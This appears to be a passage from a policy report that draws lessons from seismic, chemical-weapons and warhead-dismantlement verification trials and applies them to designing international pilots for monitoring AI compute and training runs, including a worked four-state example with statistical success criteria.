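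The system still needed better data security and a way to prove that nobody had altered a station's data. Ringdal (1996), in *Monitoring a CTBT*, gives a target of locating events on land to within 1,000 square kilometres. In the first 18 months, the area in which a moderate event could be placed with 90% confidence averaged about 8,000 square kilometres worldwide. The shortfall mattered because the treaty limits an on-site inspection to 1,000 square kilometres. The international centre publishes measurements that help governments judge whether an event was a nuclear explosion, but it leaves the decision to them.

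The tests showed that rival states could pool their data and that one centre could process it quickly enough, but they could not show whether governments would accept the ban. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty opened for signature in September 1996, 20 years after the group's creation and 12 years after its first large test. The treaty organisation's own centre in Vienna took over from Arlington in February 2000. The monitoring system is operating, although the treaty is still not in force because several states that must ratify it have not done so.

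### Trial inspections at chemical plants

Seismic stations can detect an explosion from thousands of kilometres away, but the negotiators of a chemical weapons ban needed inspectors to go inside ordinary chemical plants, because those plants can make ingredients for nerve agents. These inspections would affect private companies, which earlier arms control treaties had rarely done.

In a national trial inspection, a government rehearsed the draft treaty at a plant in its own country. Its officials played the international inspectors, and the company's staff showed them around and answered their questions. The UN's *National trial inspections* (June 1989) was the final report of the chairman who led consultations on these trials, but governments continued to hold them. Conference on Disarmament papers from the following months include reports from Egypt and from France, which had held its second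 trial. According to a later Conference list, New Zealand reported on a trial in February 1991. The list also mentions two joint practice challenge inspections.

In its 1984 draft of the Chemical Weapons Convention, the United States proposed challenge inspections, which a country can demand if it suspects another of violating the treaty. West Germany rehearsed one and described it in its *Report on a trial challenge inspection* (1990).

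Companies provided expertise as well as premises. Their staff knew which records would answer an inspector's question and which requests would interrupt production or expose a trade secret. Australia also brought governments and chemical companies together in Canberra in September 1989 to discuss the treaty. Companies had good reason to take part because they would have to follow whatever rules the diplomats wrote.

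An inspector needs to know which chemicals a plant makes and roughly how much, but usually not the catalyst, the exact temperature or the customers. The draft treaty already had an annex on confidential information. A study of that annex by the Italian institute IAI drew on the trials and found that they produced much useful information for improving the treaty and gave governments practice.

Governments signed the finished Chemical Weapons Convention in January 1993. It limits routine visits to 96 hours at plants that handle the more sensitive industrial chemicals and to 24 hours at most others. During a challenge inspection, the host can use managed access, which means restricting what inspectors see while still letting them check compliance. For example, the host may:

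- remove sensitive papers from offices
- cover equipment and displays
- log off computers
- limit the analysis of samples to whether listed chemicals are present
- let inspectors choose a number of rooms at random instead of opening every room

Random choice protects most of a site's secrets and still gives a cheat something to worry about. Suppose a building has 40 rooms, four of them contain evidence of a banned activity, and the inspectors may enter ten. The chance that they miss all four is

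(30 × 29 × 28 × 27) ÷ (40 × 39 × 38 × 37) ≈ 0.30

so they have a 70% chance of finding at least one. If the evidence is all in one room, their chance falls to 25%. A host that refuses access to something must also make every reasonable effort to address the inspectors' concern in another way.

These rules came from direct bargaining by governments and companies as well as from the trials. The trials did not settle the dispute over challenge inspections. Cooper, a technical adviser to the British delegation, wrote in *Inspections on Request* (1990) that their scope presented "a particular difficulty". Nine months later, *Arms Control* (1991), a report by the US Congress's audit office, the GAO, still listed how to carry out these inspections as unresolved. Under the eventual compromise, a host can wait up to 108 hours after inspectors enter the country before letting them into the site. A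 dishonest government could use those four and a half days to clean up, although traces of chemicals can be hard to remove.

A trial inspection at a willing company's plant, with inspectors from the same country, can show how long a visit takes and which questions cause trouble. It reveals little about how a government would treat foreign inspectors when it had something to hide. The Chemical Weapons Convention came into force in April 1997, almost eight years after the chairman's final report on the trials. In its first 25 years, no member requested a challenge inspection, the most contentious part of the system, so these inspections had only been rehearsed.

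### Verifying a warhead without learning its design

A warhead's design is a much more dangerous secret than a chemical recipe. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, nuclear states may not help non-nuclear states build nuclear weapons, and non-nuclear states may not seek or receive such help. An inspection that revealed a design to a non-nuclear state could therefore put both states in breach of the treaty.

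In 2005 Britain offered to work with other countries on verifying nuclear disarmament. It contacted Norway in 2006, and the two countries began research in 2007 (UK-Norway Initiative, 2012). Hoibraten (2011) calls their work the first collaboration on dismantlement verification between a state with nuclear weapons and one without them. They began with the dismantlement of one warhead, which they considered the easiest task.

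The two countries swapped roles for the exercise, with Norway playing a nuclear state that hosted the inspection and Britain playing a state without nuclear weapons. Because the Norwegian hosts had no real warhead, their mistakes could not reveal a real design. According to the UK government, the British team visited the mock-up site in December 2008 and negotiated what it could inspect. The team returned in June 2009 to monitor the dismantlement of one imaginary warhead.

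Inspectors can monitor the dismantling of a real weapon by following the containers, because watching the technicians work would show them how the weapon is built. They measure the radiation from a closed container that supposedly holds a warhead, seal it and track it to the workshop. They search the workshop before and after the work, then measure and seal the containers of parts that come out. If the seals are intact and nothing has left by another route, they can conclude that the parts came from the object that went in.

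However, a detailed radiation measurement can reveal what a warhead is made of. Britain and Norway therefore developed an information barrier, which Mykkeltveit (2012) describes as a device that processes data from a detector. The device compares the measurement with criteria that both sides have agreed and shows inspectors only a pass or a fail. The two countries jointly designed two prototypes and first tested them in the field during the June 2009 visit, according to the UK-Norway Initiative (2010).

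The host may fear that such a device secretly stores or transmits the measurement, and the inspectors may fear that the host has rigged it to always show a pass. Joint design helps, but someone could still tamper with the finished device. One remedy is to make several identical copies and let the inspectors choose at random which to use and which to take apart. They cannot take apart the one they have used, because it may still contain secrets.

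A pass also shows only that the object matches the criteria. If a state presented a convincing fake at the start, inspectors could track it without error and still verify nothing useful. To rule this out, they would have to confirm where the object came from, perhaps by tracking it from a deployed missile, which would require access to even more sensitive places. A real agreement might also cover hundreds of warheads at several sites.

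The exercises showed that a state without nuclear weapons could help design and carry out such an inspection, but they did not prove that either side would trust the result for a real warhead. The countries held another managed access exercise in 2010, described in *Further Research into Managed Access of Inspectors During Warhead Dismantlement Verification* (2012). Five years later, the UK-Norway Initiative (2015) was still studying managed access, information barriers and how inspectors gain confidence in a verification process. A larger partnership of states, IPNDV, held its own exercise, and its *Walkthrough Exercise Summary* concluded that suitable methods might exist but tough challenges remained. More than 20 years after Britain's offer, no treaty requires a state to let international inspectors verify the dismantlement of its warheads.

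### What carries over to AI

Technical work can start before governments agree on a treaty. The seismologists had worked together for more than 17 years when the test ban talks opened, so the negotiators had a working system to build on. AI institutes and engineers could test ways to exchange incident reports or count chips while governments argue over what to limit. But a successful trial will not produce a treaty by itself, as Britain and Norway have found.

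Governments cannot spend 20 years testing how to monitor AI. Earthquakes produced the same kinds of waves in 1996 as in 1976, so seismologists could spend those years improving their instruments and methods. But on the trend that Ho and colleagues cited, the computing power needed to reach a fixed level of AI performance would fall by a factor of a million over 12 years, the time between the first large seismic test and the treaty. A compute threshold chosen at the start of such a programme would be useless by the end.

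A monitoring system's message formats, contact points, seals and rules for handling secrets should still work when new models appear, so they are worth testing early and writing into an agreement. Tests of what a model can do may need replacing within months, so a treaty should let a technical body update them without asking every parliament to ratify the change.

AI monitoring also lacks some of the physical evidence that helped arms control. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) cites equipment used under a 1987 treaty between the United States and the Soviet Union to distinguish types of missile by their neutron emissions. Trained experts can check such a measurement against an objective standard. According to the paper, AI has no comparable method for detecting a potential harm before it happens, and research into models' internal workings cannot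 yet provide evidence that all experts would accept.

That objection applies more strongly to judging whether a model is dangerous than to measuring how much computing a data centre has done, because chips and electricity are physical. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* concentrates on AI development that needs very large numbers of specialised chips, partly because verification looks more feasible there. Seismologists could practise every day on natural earthquakes. Data-centre inspectors could similarly practise on ordinary training runs, but there are no regular AI catastrophes on which to test a warning system.

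Experts disagreed even when they had good physical data. In 1996 two teams at the Arlington centre analysed the same data independently, and their results differed mainly for events near the limit of what the system could detect. AI institutes should expect a similar pattern. They may agree about very weak and very strong models but disagree about those near a capability threshold, where governments most need an answer. The seismologists reduced their disagreements by using one centre and giving everyone the raw data. A single AI testing centre could also apply one method, but developers would not let it send their model weights and logs to every member, so outsiders would find it harder to check its work.

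Managed access would suit a data centre quite well. The operator could cover screens and log off computers, and inspectors could choose racks of chips at random. But while a chemical inspector can test for a listed substance without learning how it was made, an AI inspector may need the code and training data to confirm what a developer did, and these would reveal how the model was made. An information barrier could run an agreed check on the code and data and show only the result, but the developer and the inspectors would first have to trust it, as in the warhead exercises.

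The chemical trials are the closest precedent for AI because private companies owned the plants. Governments and research institutes ran most of the seismic stations, and governments own the warheads, so officials could largely decide to take part. With chemical plants, governments had to persuade the companies or, later, compel them by national law. They had many plants from which to find a volunteer, and what they learned at one would apply to others. There are so few frontier AI developers that a trial with the most cooperative one may reveal little about the rest. These developers also employ many of the people who understand the technology best, so governments need their help to design a trial but should not let them decide alone what counts as success. Ringdal found that evaluation of the seismic system worked better when the evaluators were experts who understood the system but did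 not run it.

Recruiting countries for an AI trial will take effort. Ringdal reported that recruiting participants for the third seismic test was harder and slower than expected, and that money, equipment and training from other countries were essential. An AI trial that invites poorer countries without such help will probably have the same uneven coverage as the seismic tests.

The seismic group, however, included the main rivals from the beginning. The Soviet Union and the United States each ran a data centre in 1984, when relations between them were very poor, and both received the same earthquake data. China is outside the AI testing network, but American and Chinese engineers could start with material that neither side considers secret, such as an open-weight model or power readings from a publicly funded computer. They could compare their results before anyone asks to see a frontier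 developer's logs.

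## How to design and judge a pilot

At the UN's Geneva session, several speakers proposed testing AI oversight in regulatory sandboxes (supervised product trials) run by more than one country. Bogantes Zamora and Finlay want a small group of countries to jointly pilot a handful of these and share the results openly, to show that different regulatory systems can work together. According to the United Nations' *Thematic discussion 3*, an automatic transcript, Gill suggested connecting national sandboxes so that countries could run joint pilots, evaluate models and exchange evidence.

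There are many sandboxes to connect. The Datasphere Initiative (2025) had mapped 66 sandbox initiatives by early 2025, but found that cross-border work was still at an early stage.

Terminology could be an early obstacle. At the same session, Costa Rica called for a minimum set of shared terms, risk classifications, documents and incident reports before the 2027 Dialogue. Chatham House's *Can the UN close the global AI gap?* (2026) considers this achievable because the measures are technical and not overtly political. But Syed Ahmed of the technology company Infosys told the session that his firm had used an AI model to try to match different rules and found it much harder than expected. He said that "transparency" in one international standard means that a model's output can be explained, while under the EU's AI Act it means that a company can produce evidence such as system logs.

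Regulators use a sandbox to learn whether a product can comply with their rules, whereas governments need a monitoring pilot to show whether inspectors would notice violations. A medical AI tool could do very well in a sandbox without anyone finding out whether the regulator would have caught a false declaration.

### The financial regulators' trial

Bogantes Zamora and Finlay cite the Global Financial Innovation Network (GFIN) as proof that regulators can already test products together across borders. The FCA, Britain's financial regulator, consulted on a "global sandbox" in 2018. In January 2019, 17 regulators in the network invited firms to apply for a pilot. The network has grown from 12 founding members to more than 70 organisations, according to the FCA's *Global Financial Innovation Network (GFIN)*.

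GFIN's *Cross-border testing* (2020) reports that the regulators received 44 applications and chose eight firms to draw up test plans. After six months of work, none of the firms had a plan that satisfied every jurisdiction involved, so no test took place.

Some firms' products were not ready. Others sold software that helps banks follow regulations. Regulators would admit these firms only if they had a regulated financial firm as a partner, and they struggled to find one abroad. The regulators had also assumed that "cross-border testing" needed no definition, but some applicants wanted to offer a service across a border while others only wanted an introduction to a foreign regulator. Firms had to apply separately to each regulator, usually four to six of them, and sometimes applied to one with no authority over their product. Few large or international firms applied.

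Having to satisfy everyone was a serious obstacle in itself. If each regulator accepted 60% of firms and decided independently, a firm that needed approval from five would have about an 8% chance (0.6^5) of getting it.

The network tried again in October 2020 with a definition, a single application form, a guide to each regulator's powers, and a lead regulator as each firm's main contact. GFIN's *The Global Financial Innovation Network Cross-Border Testing Initiative* (2022) reports the results.

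| | 2019 pilot | 2020–21 round |
|---|---|---|
| Regulators | 17 | 23 |
| Time to apply | One month | About two months |
| Applications | 44 | 38 |
| Firms that began planning a test | 8 | 9, although the outcomes GFIN lists add up to 8 |
| Live tests | 0 | 2 |

One of the two tests involved Bedrock AI, a Canadian company whose software searches corporate disclosures for signs of trouble. Although the test was called "cross-border", the regulators involved were all Canadian: the securities regulators of Alberta, British Columbia, Ontario and Quebec. In the other test, a Polish company, BR-AG, developed templates for sustainability reports with regulators from Lithuania, Bahrain, Bermuda, Kazakhstan and the United Arab Emirates. Two rounds and 82 applications had therefore produced one international test, of a reporting tool that posed little risk to the public.

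The regulators said Bedrock's software did in seconds what would take an expert several hours. GFIN gives no figure for how many of the software's warnings were wrong. Participants later concluded that they should have discussed the evaluation criteria in more detail before the test, because they reshaped the product partway through. They also wished they had signed agreements on confidentiality and staffing in advance, and allowed more time.

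GFIN is a useful source of advice for an AI pilot, but it hardly proves that cross-border sandboxes work. Its members already had legal authority over finance and years of experience with domestic sandboxes, while most governments have neither for frontier AI.

### Sandboxes under the EU AI Act

The AI Act requires every EU country to have at least one AI sandbox, its own or one it shares with others. The EU moved the deadline from August 2026 to 2 August 2027, according to the Council of the EU's *Artificial Intelligence*.

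In August 2025, only Spain had a working sandbox, five countries were setting one up, four intended to and 16 had not announced any plans, according to a count cited in Marcelin's *AI regulatory sandboxes* (2026). The Regulatory Review's *Will AI Regulatory Sandboxes Work?* (2026) still counted only one in May 2026. *Unlocking innovation* lists Denmark's as operational too, so the counts may define a working sandbox differently. Spain's opened in 2025 with 12 high-risk AI systems, and by December the Spanish authority had used the experience to publish guidelines on complying with the Act.

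A monitoring pilot could borrow several rules from the EU AI Act's article on regulatory sandboxes (ai-act-law.eu, *Art. 57 AI Act AI regulatory sandboxes*). Under that article, the company and the regulator agree on a plan with a time limit, and the regulator can stop the test if nobody can reduce a significant risk. A company that follows the plan and the regulator's guidance in good faith cannot receive an administrative fine under the Act, although it remains liable for any damage to others. A monitoring pilot would need similar protection, because no operator will agree to stage a violation it could be fined for.

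The Act's publication rule is less suitable because the public can see the regulator's report on each company's test only if the regulator and the company both agree. Regulators must publish at least a summary of their yearly reports, including incidents and lessons learned.

The Act also allows, but does not require, the European Commission's AI Office to open a sandbox for the AI systems it supervises. These include products that a company builds on its own general-purpose model, so such a sandbox is the most likely place in the EU to try out oversight of a frontier developer.

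Companies might look for the country with the most lenient sandbox. *Unboxing the complexity of the AI regulatory sandboxes ecosystem* recommends joint sandboxes partly to prevent this. On 4 December 2026, the Council announced that EU countries had agreed on a non-binding recommendation covering sandboxes for all kinds of products. It encourages cross-border sandboxes with clearly divided responsibilities, procedures for ending experiments that fail, and joint guidance on evaluating the results (The Brussels Times, *Regulatory sandboxes gain EU-wide support, aiming to ease risks for innovators*, 2026). Divissenko (2026), in *National Regulatory Sandboxes*, sees the Commission's original proposal as a quiet attempt to simplify regulation from the bottom up. That is a reasonable aim, but a sandbox built to speed up innovation will not automatically measure how well regulators detect cheating.

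### Rules for a fair trial

A pilot should answer one main question, such as whether inspectors can detect a training run that a data centre has left out of its declaration. If the same pilot also tests incident reporting, public trust and cooperation between ministries, its organisers can claim success based on whichever part went best.

The organisers then need a baseline, the result officials would get without the new mechanism. If officials can already find 12 of 20 hidden training runs by reading invoices and job logs, a power meter that helps them find 13 is probably not worth installing.

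The organisers should also arrange for some sites to break the rule, because a clean report on honest volunteers could mean that the method detects nothing. They should not tell the inspectors which sites will break it, when or how often. A separate team should design these staged violations and try hard to hide them. Someone at each site has to know about them in case of an accident, and the participating governments must agree beforehand on what to do if inspectors uncover a real violation.

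Before the pilot starts, the governments should publish what results would count as success and what events would stop it early, such as a leak of confidential data. Otherwise, a government that has spent two years on the pilot will be tempted to call almost any result encouraging.

The judge should be independent of the inspectors, the companies and any office that hopes to run the permanent system. The judge keeps a sealed list of the staged violations and compares it with the inspectors' findings at the end. The published results should include the missed violations, the false alarms and the hours worked, even if the judge has to withhold details of an evasion method that still works.

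A pilot also needs a deadline for governments to adopt, revise or drop the mechanism. They should agree in advance on what happens if they miss the deadline. Continuing the checks until they decide puts pressure on governments that would like to stall, whereas ending the checks rewards stalling.

### What the numbers can show

Suppose a country has 50 large data centres, two of which are breaking the rules, and inspectors visit ten at random. They miss both violators only if both are among the 40 sites they do not visit. The chance of that is

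(40 ÷ 50) × (39 ÷ 49) ≈ 0.64

so they have only a 36% chance of visiting at least one violator. To raise it to 90%, they would have to visit 34 of the 50 sites.

This assumes that inspectors always recognise a violation when they visit. If they recognise it 90% of the time, 34 visits give them about an 85% chance of catching at least one violator.

Better information can replace many visits. If chip sales and electricity records let inspectors narrow the search to 15 sites that include both violators, visiting ten of those sites at random gives them a 90% chance of reaching at least one violator. A pilot could therefore achieve more by improving the records than by adding inspections. But a violator could keep its records looking normal, so inspectors should still choose some sites at random, regardless of what the records show.

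Small trials also leave a lot of doubt about how often inspectors miss violations. If inspectors catch all 20 staged violations, their true miss rate could still be as high as about 14% at 95% confidence, because inspectors who miss 14% of violations would have about a 5% chance of catching all 20 (0.86^20 ≈ 0.05). If they catch 18 of the 20, the true miss rate could be as high as 28%.

| Staged violations, all caught | Highest miss rate still plausible at 95% confidence |
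|---|---|
| 20 | 14% |
| 59 | 5% |
| 299 | 1% |

No government is likely to stage 299 hidden training runs, so a pilot can realistically show that a method catches most violations, but not that it almost never fails.

False alarms create a further problem when violations are rare. Suppose developers and data centres file 10,000 declarations, of which 1% are false. The inspectors' method catches 90% of the false ones and wrongly flags 5% of the honest ones:

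- 90 of the 100 false declarations raise an alarm.
- 495 of the 9,900 honest declarations also raise an alarm.
- Of the 585 alarms, 90 are real, or about 15%.

An alarm from this method would justify asking for more records but would be very weak grounds for a fine. If inspectors applied a second check with the same error rates to the 585 flagged declarations, it would flag 81 false declarations and about 25 honest ones, so about 77% of the remaining alarms would be real. But the two checks together would miss 19 of the 100 false declarations instead of 10. The improvement also depends on the two checks making unrelated mistakes, and an unusual but honest job that caused a false alarm on one power meter might cause one on a second meter too.

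The same method would look far better in a pilot with 20 staged violations and 20 honest cases. It would typically raise 18 correct alarms and one false one, so about 95% of its alarms would be right. The method is no more accurate, but violations make up half the pilot's cases instead of one in a hundred. Organisers should therefore publish the detection rate and the false-alarm rate separately, and use them to estimate what share of alarms would be right with the number of violations they expect in practice.

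### How a pilot can mislead

Volunteers are likely to be easier to inspect than companies that refuse to take part. GFIN had a different problem, which was that few large international firms took part. Governments can reduce the bias from relying on volunteers by choosing at random among their own publicly funded computing centres, or by making participation in a trial a condition of public contracts.

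In most trials, an operator caught in a staged violation loses nothing, whereas a company hiding a real training run might be protecting a product worth billions of dollars and would spend heavily to avoid detection. One remedy is to pay the team that hides the violations for each one the inspectors miss. The team should also be able to study the inspectors' methods between rounds, because a real violator would learn from experience. Inspectors will also look harder than they would in a real inspection if they expect half the sites to be cheating, so the organisers should not tell them the proportion.

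Models and chips may change before the results come out. If a trial takes a year and the report another six months, a training run that needed 10,000 chips at the start would need only about 1,800 by the end, on the trend Ho and colleagues cited. A power meter that easily detected the larger run might miss the smaller one. The judge could repeat a few tests on current models and equipment just before publication.

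The work of coordination can also grow faster than the number of participants. Among four countries, six pairs might need to agree on how to exchange confidential data, while among 23 countries, 253 pairs might. GFIN simplified its second round by giving each firm a lead regulator, but this placed a heavy burden on those regulators, who also had to make up for a shortage of IT experts and data analysts. A permanent AI monitoring system would have to rely on ordinary inspectors, even if the pilot used the ten best in the world.

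### Whether to test first or legislate first

People who fear that pilots will delay binding rules can point to the EU, which gave its members an extra year just to open their sandboxes. *Testbed Europe* (EU Internet Law & Policy Blog, 2026) makes the related criticism that the AI Act is a space for "perpetual experimentation", which makes the law less stable. Companies struggle to plan around rules that regulators may soon revise, and the public has no firm protection in the meantime.

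But passing a law first also leads to delay if nobody knows how to apply it. In 2023, the European Commission asked two standards bodies to write the technical standards for high-risk AI systems. The European Parliamentary Research Service's *AI Act* (2025) reports that they missed deadlines in April and August 2025. By October 2026, they had published only one standard. This was partly why the EU postponed its rules for high-risk systems from August 2026 to December 2027, and to August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. GFIN's failed first round shows the benefit of testing first. Its members discovered an undefined term and an impractical application process without much loss, and corrected both within two years. Those corrections would have been much harder if the members had already written the process into a treaty.

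Neither example justifies delaying every rule. Governments could already require developers to name a contact person, keep their logs and declare large training runs. These duties cost little, and legislators can easily change them if they work badly. Checks that might expose trade secrets or lead to a false accusation need a trial first, because those harms are harder to undo.

Legislators should probably pass a law that gives inspectors the power to carry out the checks from a set date, and run the pilot before then. The results would determine how inspectors use the power, and opponents could not block it simply by asking for another trial. Legislators would have to accept that the pilot might fail, and if it does, they should replace the check or repeal the power.

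### An illustration: one year, four states

The following plan is an invented example. It would test whether foreign inspectors can detect a training run that a data centre has left out of its log. They would use a chip count, an independent power meter and the results of re-running some logged jobs.

Each of the four states provides one publicly funded computing centre, and inspectors from the other three check it. At least one state should have no AI institute of its own, because a method that only a few experts can use will not spread far. The other states should pay for that state's training.

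| Period | Work |
|---|---|
| Before the year begins | The governments sign terms on confidentiality, staffing, legal protection and the final decision |
| Weeks 1–8 | Engineers install the meters; inspectors train; the governments publish the criteria |
| Weeks 9–12 | Inspectors record each centre's normal work |
| Weeks 13–42 | The trial runs at all four centres, with some hidden training |
| Weeks 43–48 | The judge repeats some tests on newer equipment and publishes the results |
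| Weeks 49–52 | The governments decide |

The trial runs for 30 weeks at four centres, which gives 120 weekly checks. The judge secretly chooses 60 of these at random, and for each one a separate team hides a training run that uses an open-weight model. At every check, the inspectors must state whether they think the log is complete. As a baseline, a second group of inspectors makes the same judgment from the centre's paperwork alone.

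| Measure | Adopt | Revise and repeat once | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden runs missed, out of 60 | 0–3 | 4–10 | 11 or more |
| False alarms, out of 60 honest weeks | 0–3 | 4–10 | 11 or more |
| Extra hidden runs found compared with paperwork alone | 10 or more | 5–9 | Fewer than 5 |
| Staff hours per weekly check | Up to 20 | 21–60 | More than 60 |

The worst of the four results decides the outcome. If inspectors find nearly every hidden run using paperwork alone, the pilot would count as a success, and the governments would drop the meters and keep the cheaper paperwork. A leak of protected data or damage to other users' work would stop the pilot at once.

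With three misses in 60, the true miss rate is probably below 13%, and the same calculation applies to false alarms. It treats the 60 cases as independent, but cases from the same centre share equipment and staff. The judge should therefore publish the results for each centre, because three misses at one centre would suggest a local problem that would not show in the average.

The limit on staff hours matters for a larger system. Weekly checks at 50 sites, at 20 staff hours per check, would take 52,000 hours a year, or about 31 full-time staff.

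If the results meet the criteria for adoption and the governments have not decided by week 52, the checks continue at the four centres. A government that wants to leave must publish its reasons. Adoption at this stage would cover only those four centres, and an alarm would lead to a request for more records instead of a penalty.

The four states should repeat the trial at a commercial data centre, with newer chips and different inspectors, before extending the checks to other countries. They should invite at least one state that distrusts them to help choose the staged violations. If the new inspectors meet the same criteria and the operator's secrets stay protected, the four states would have good grounds to write the checks into a wider agreement that sets a date for retesting them.
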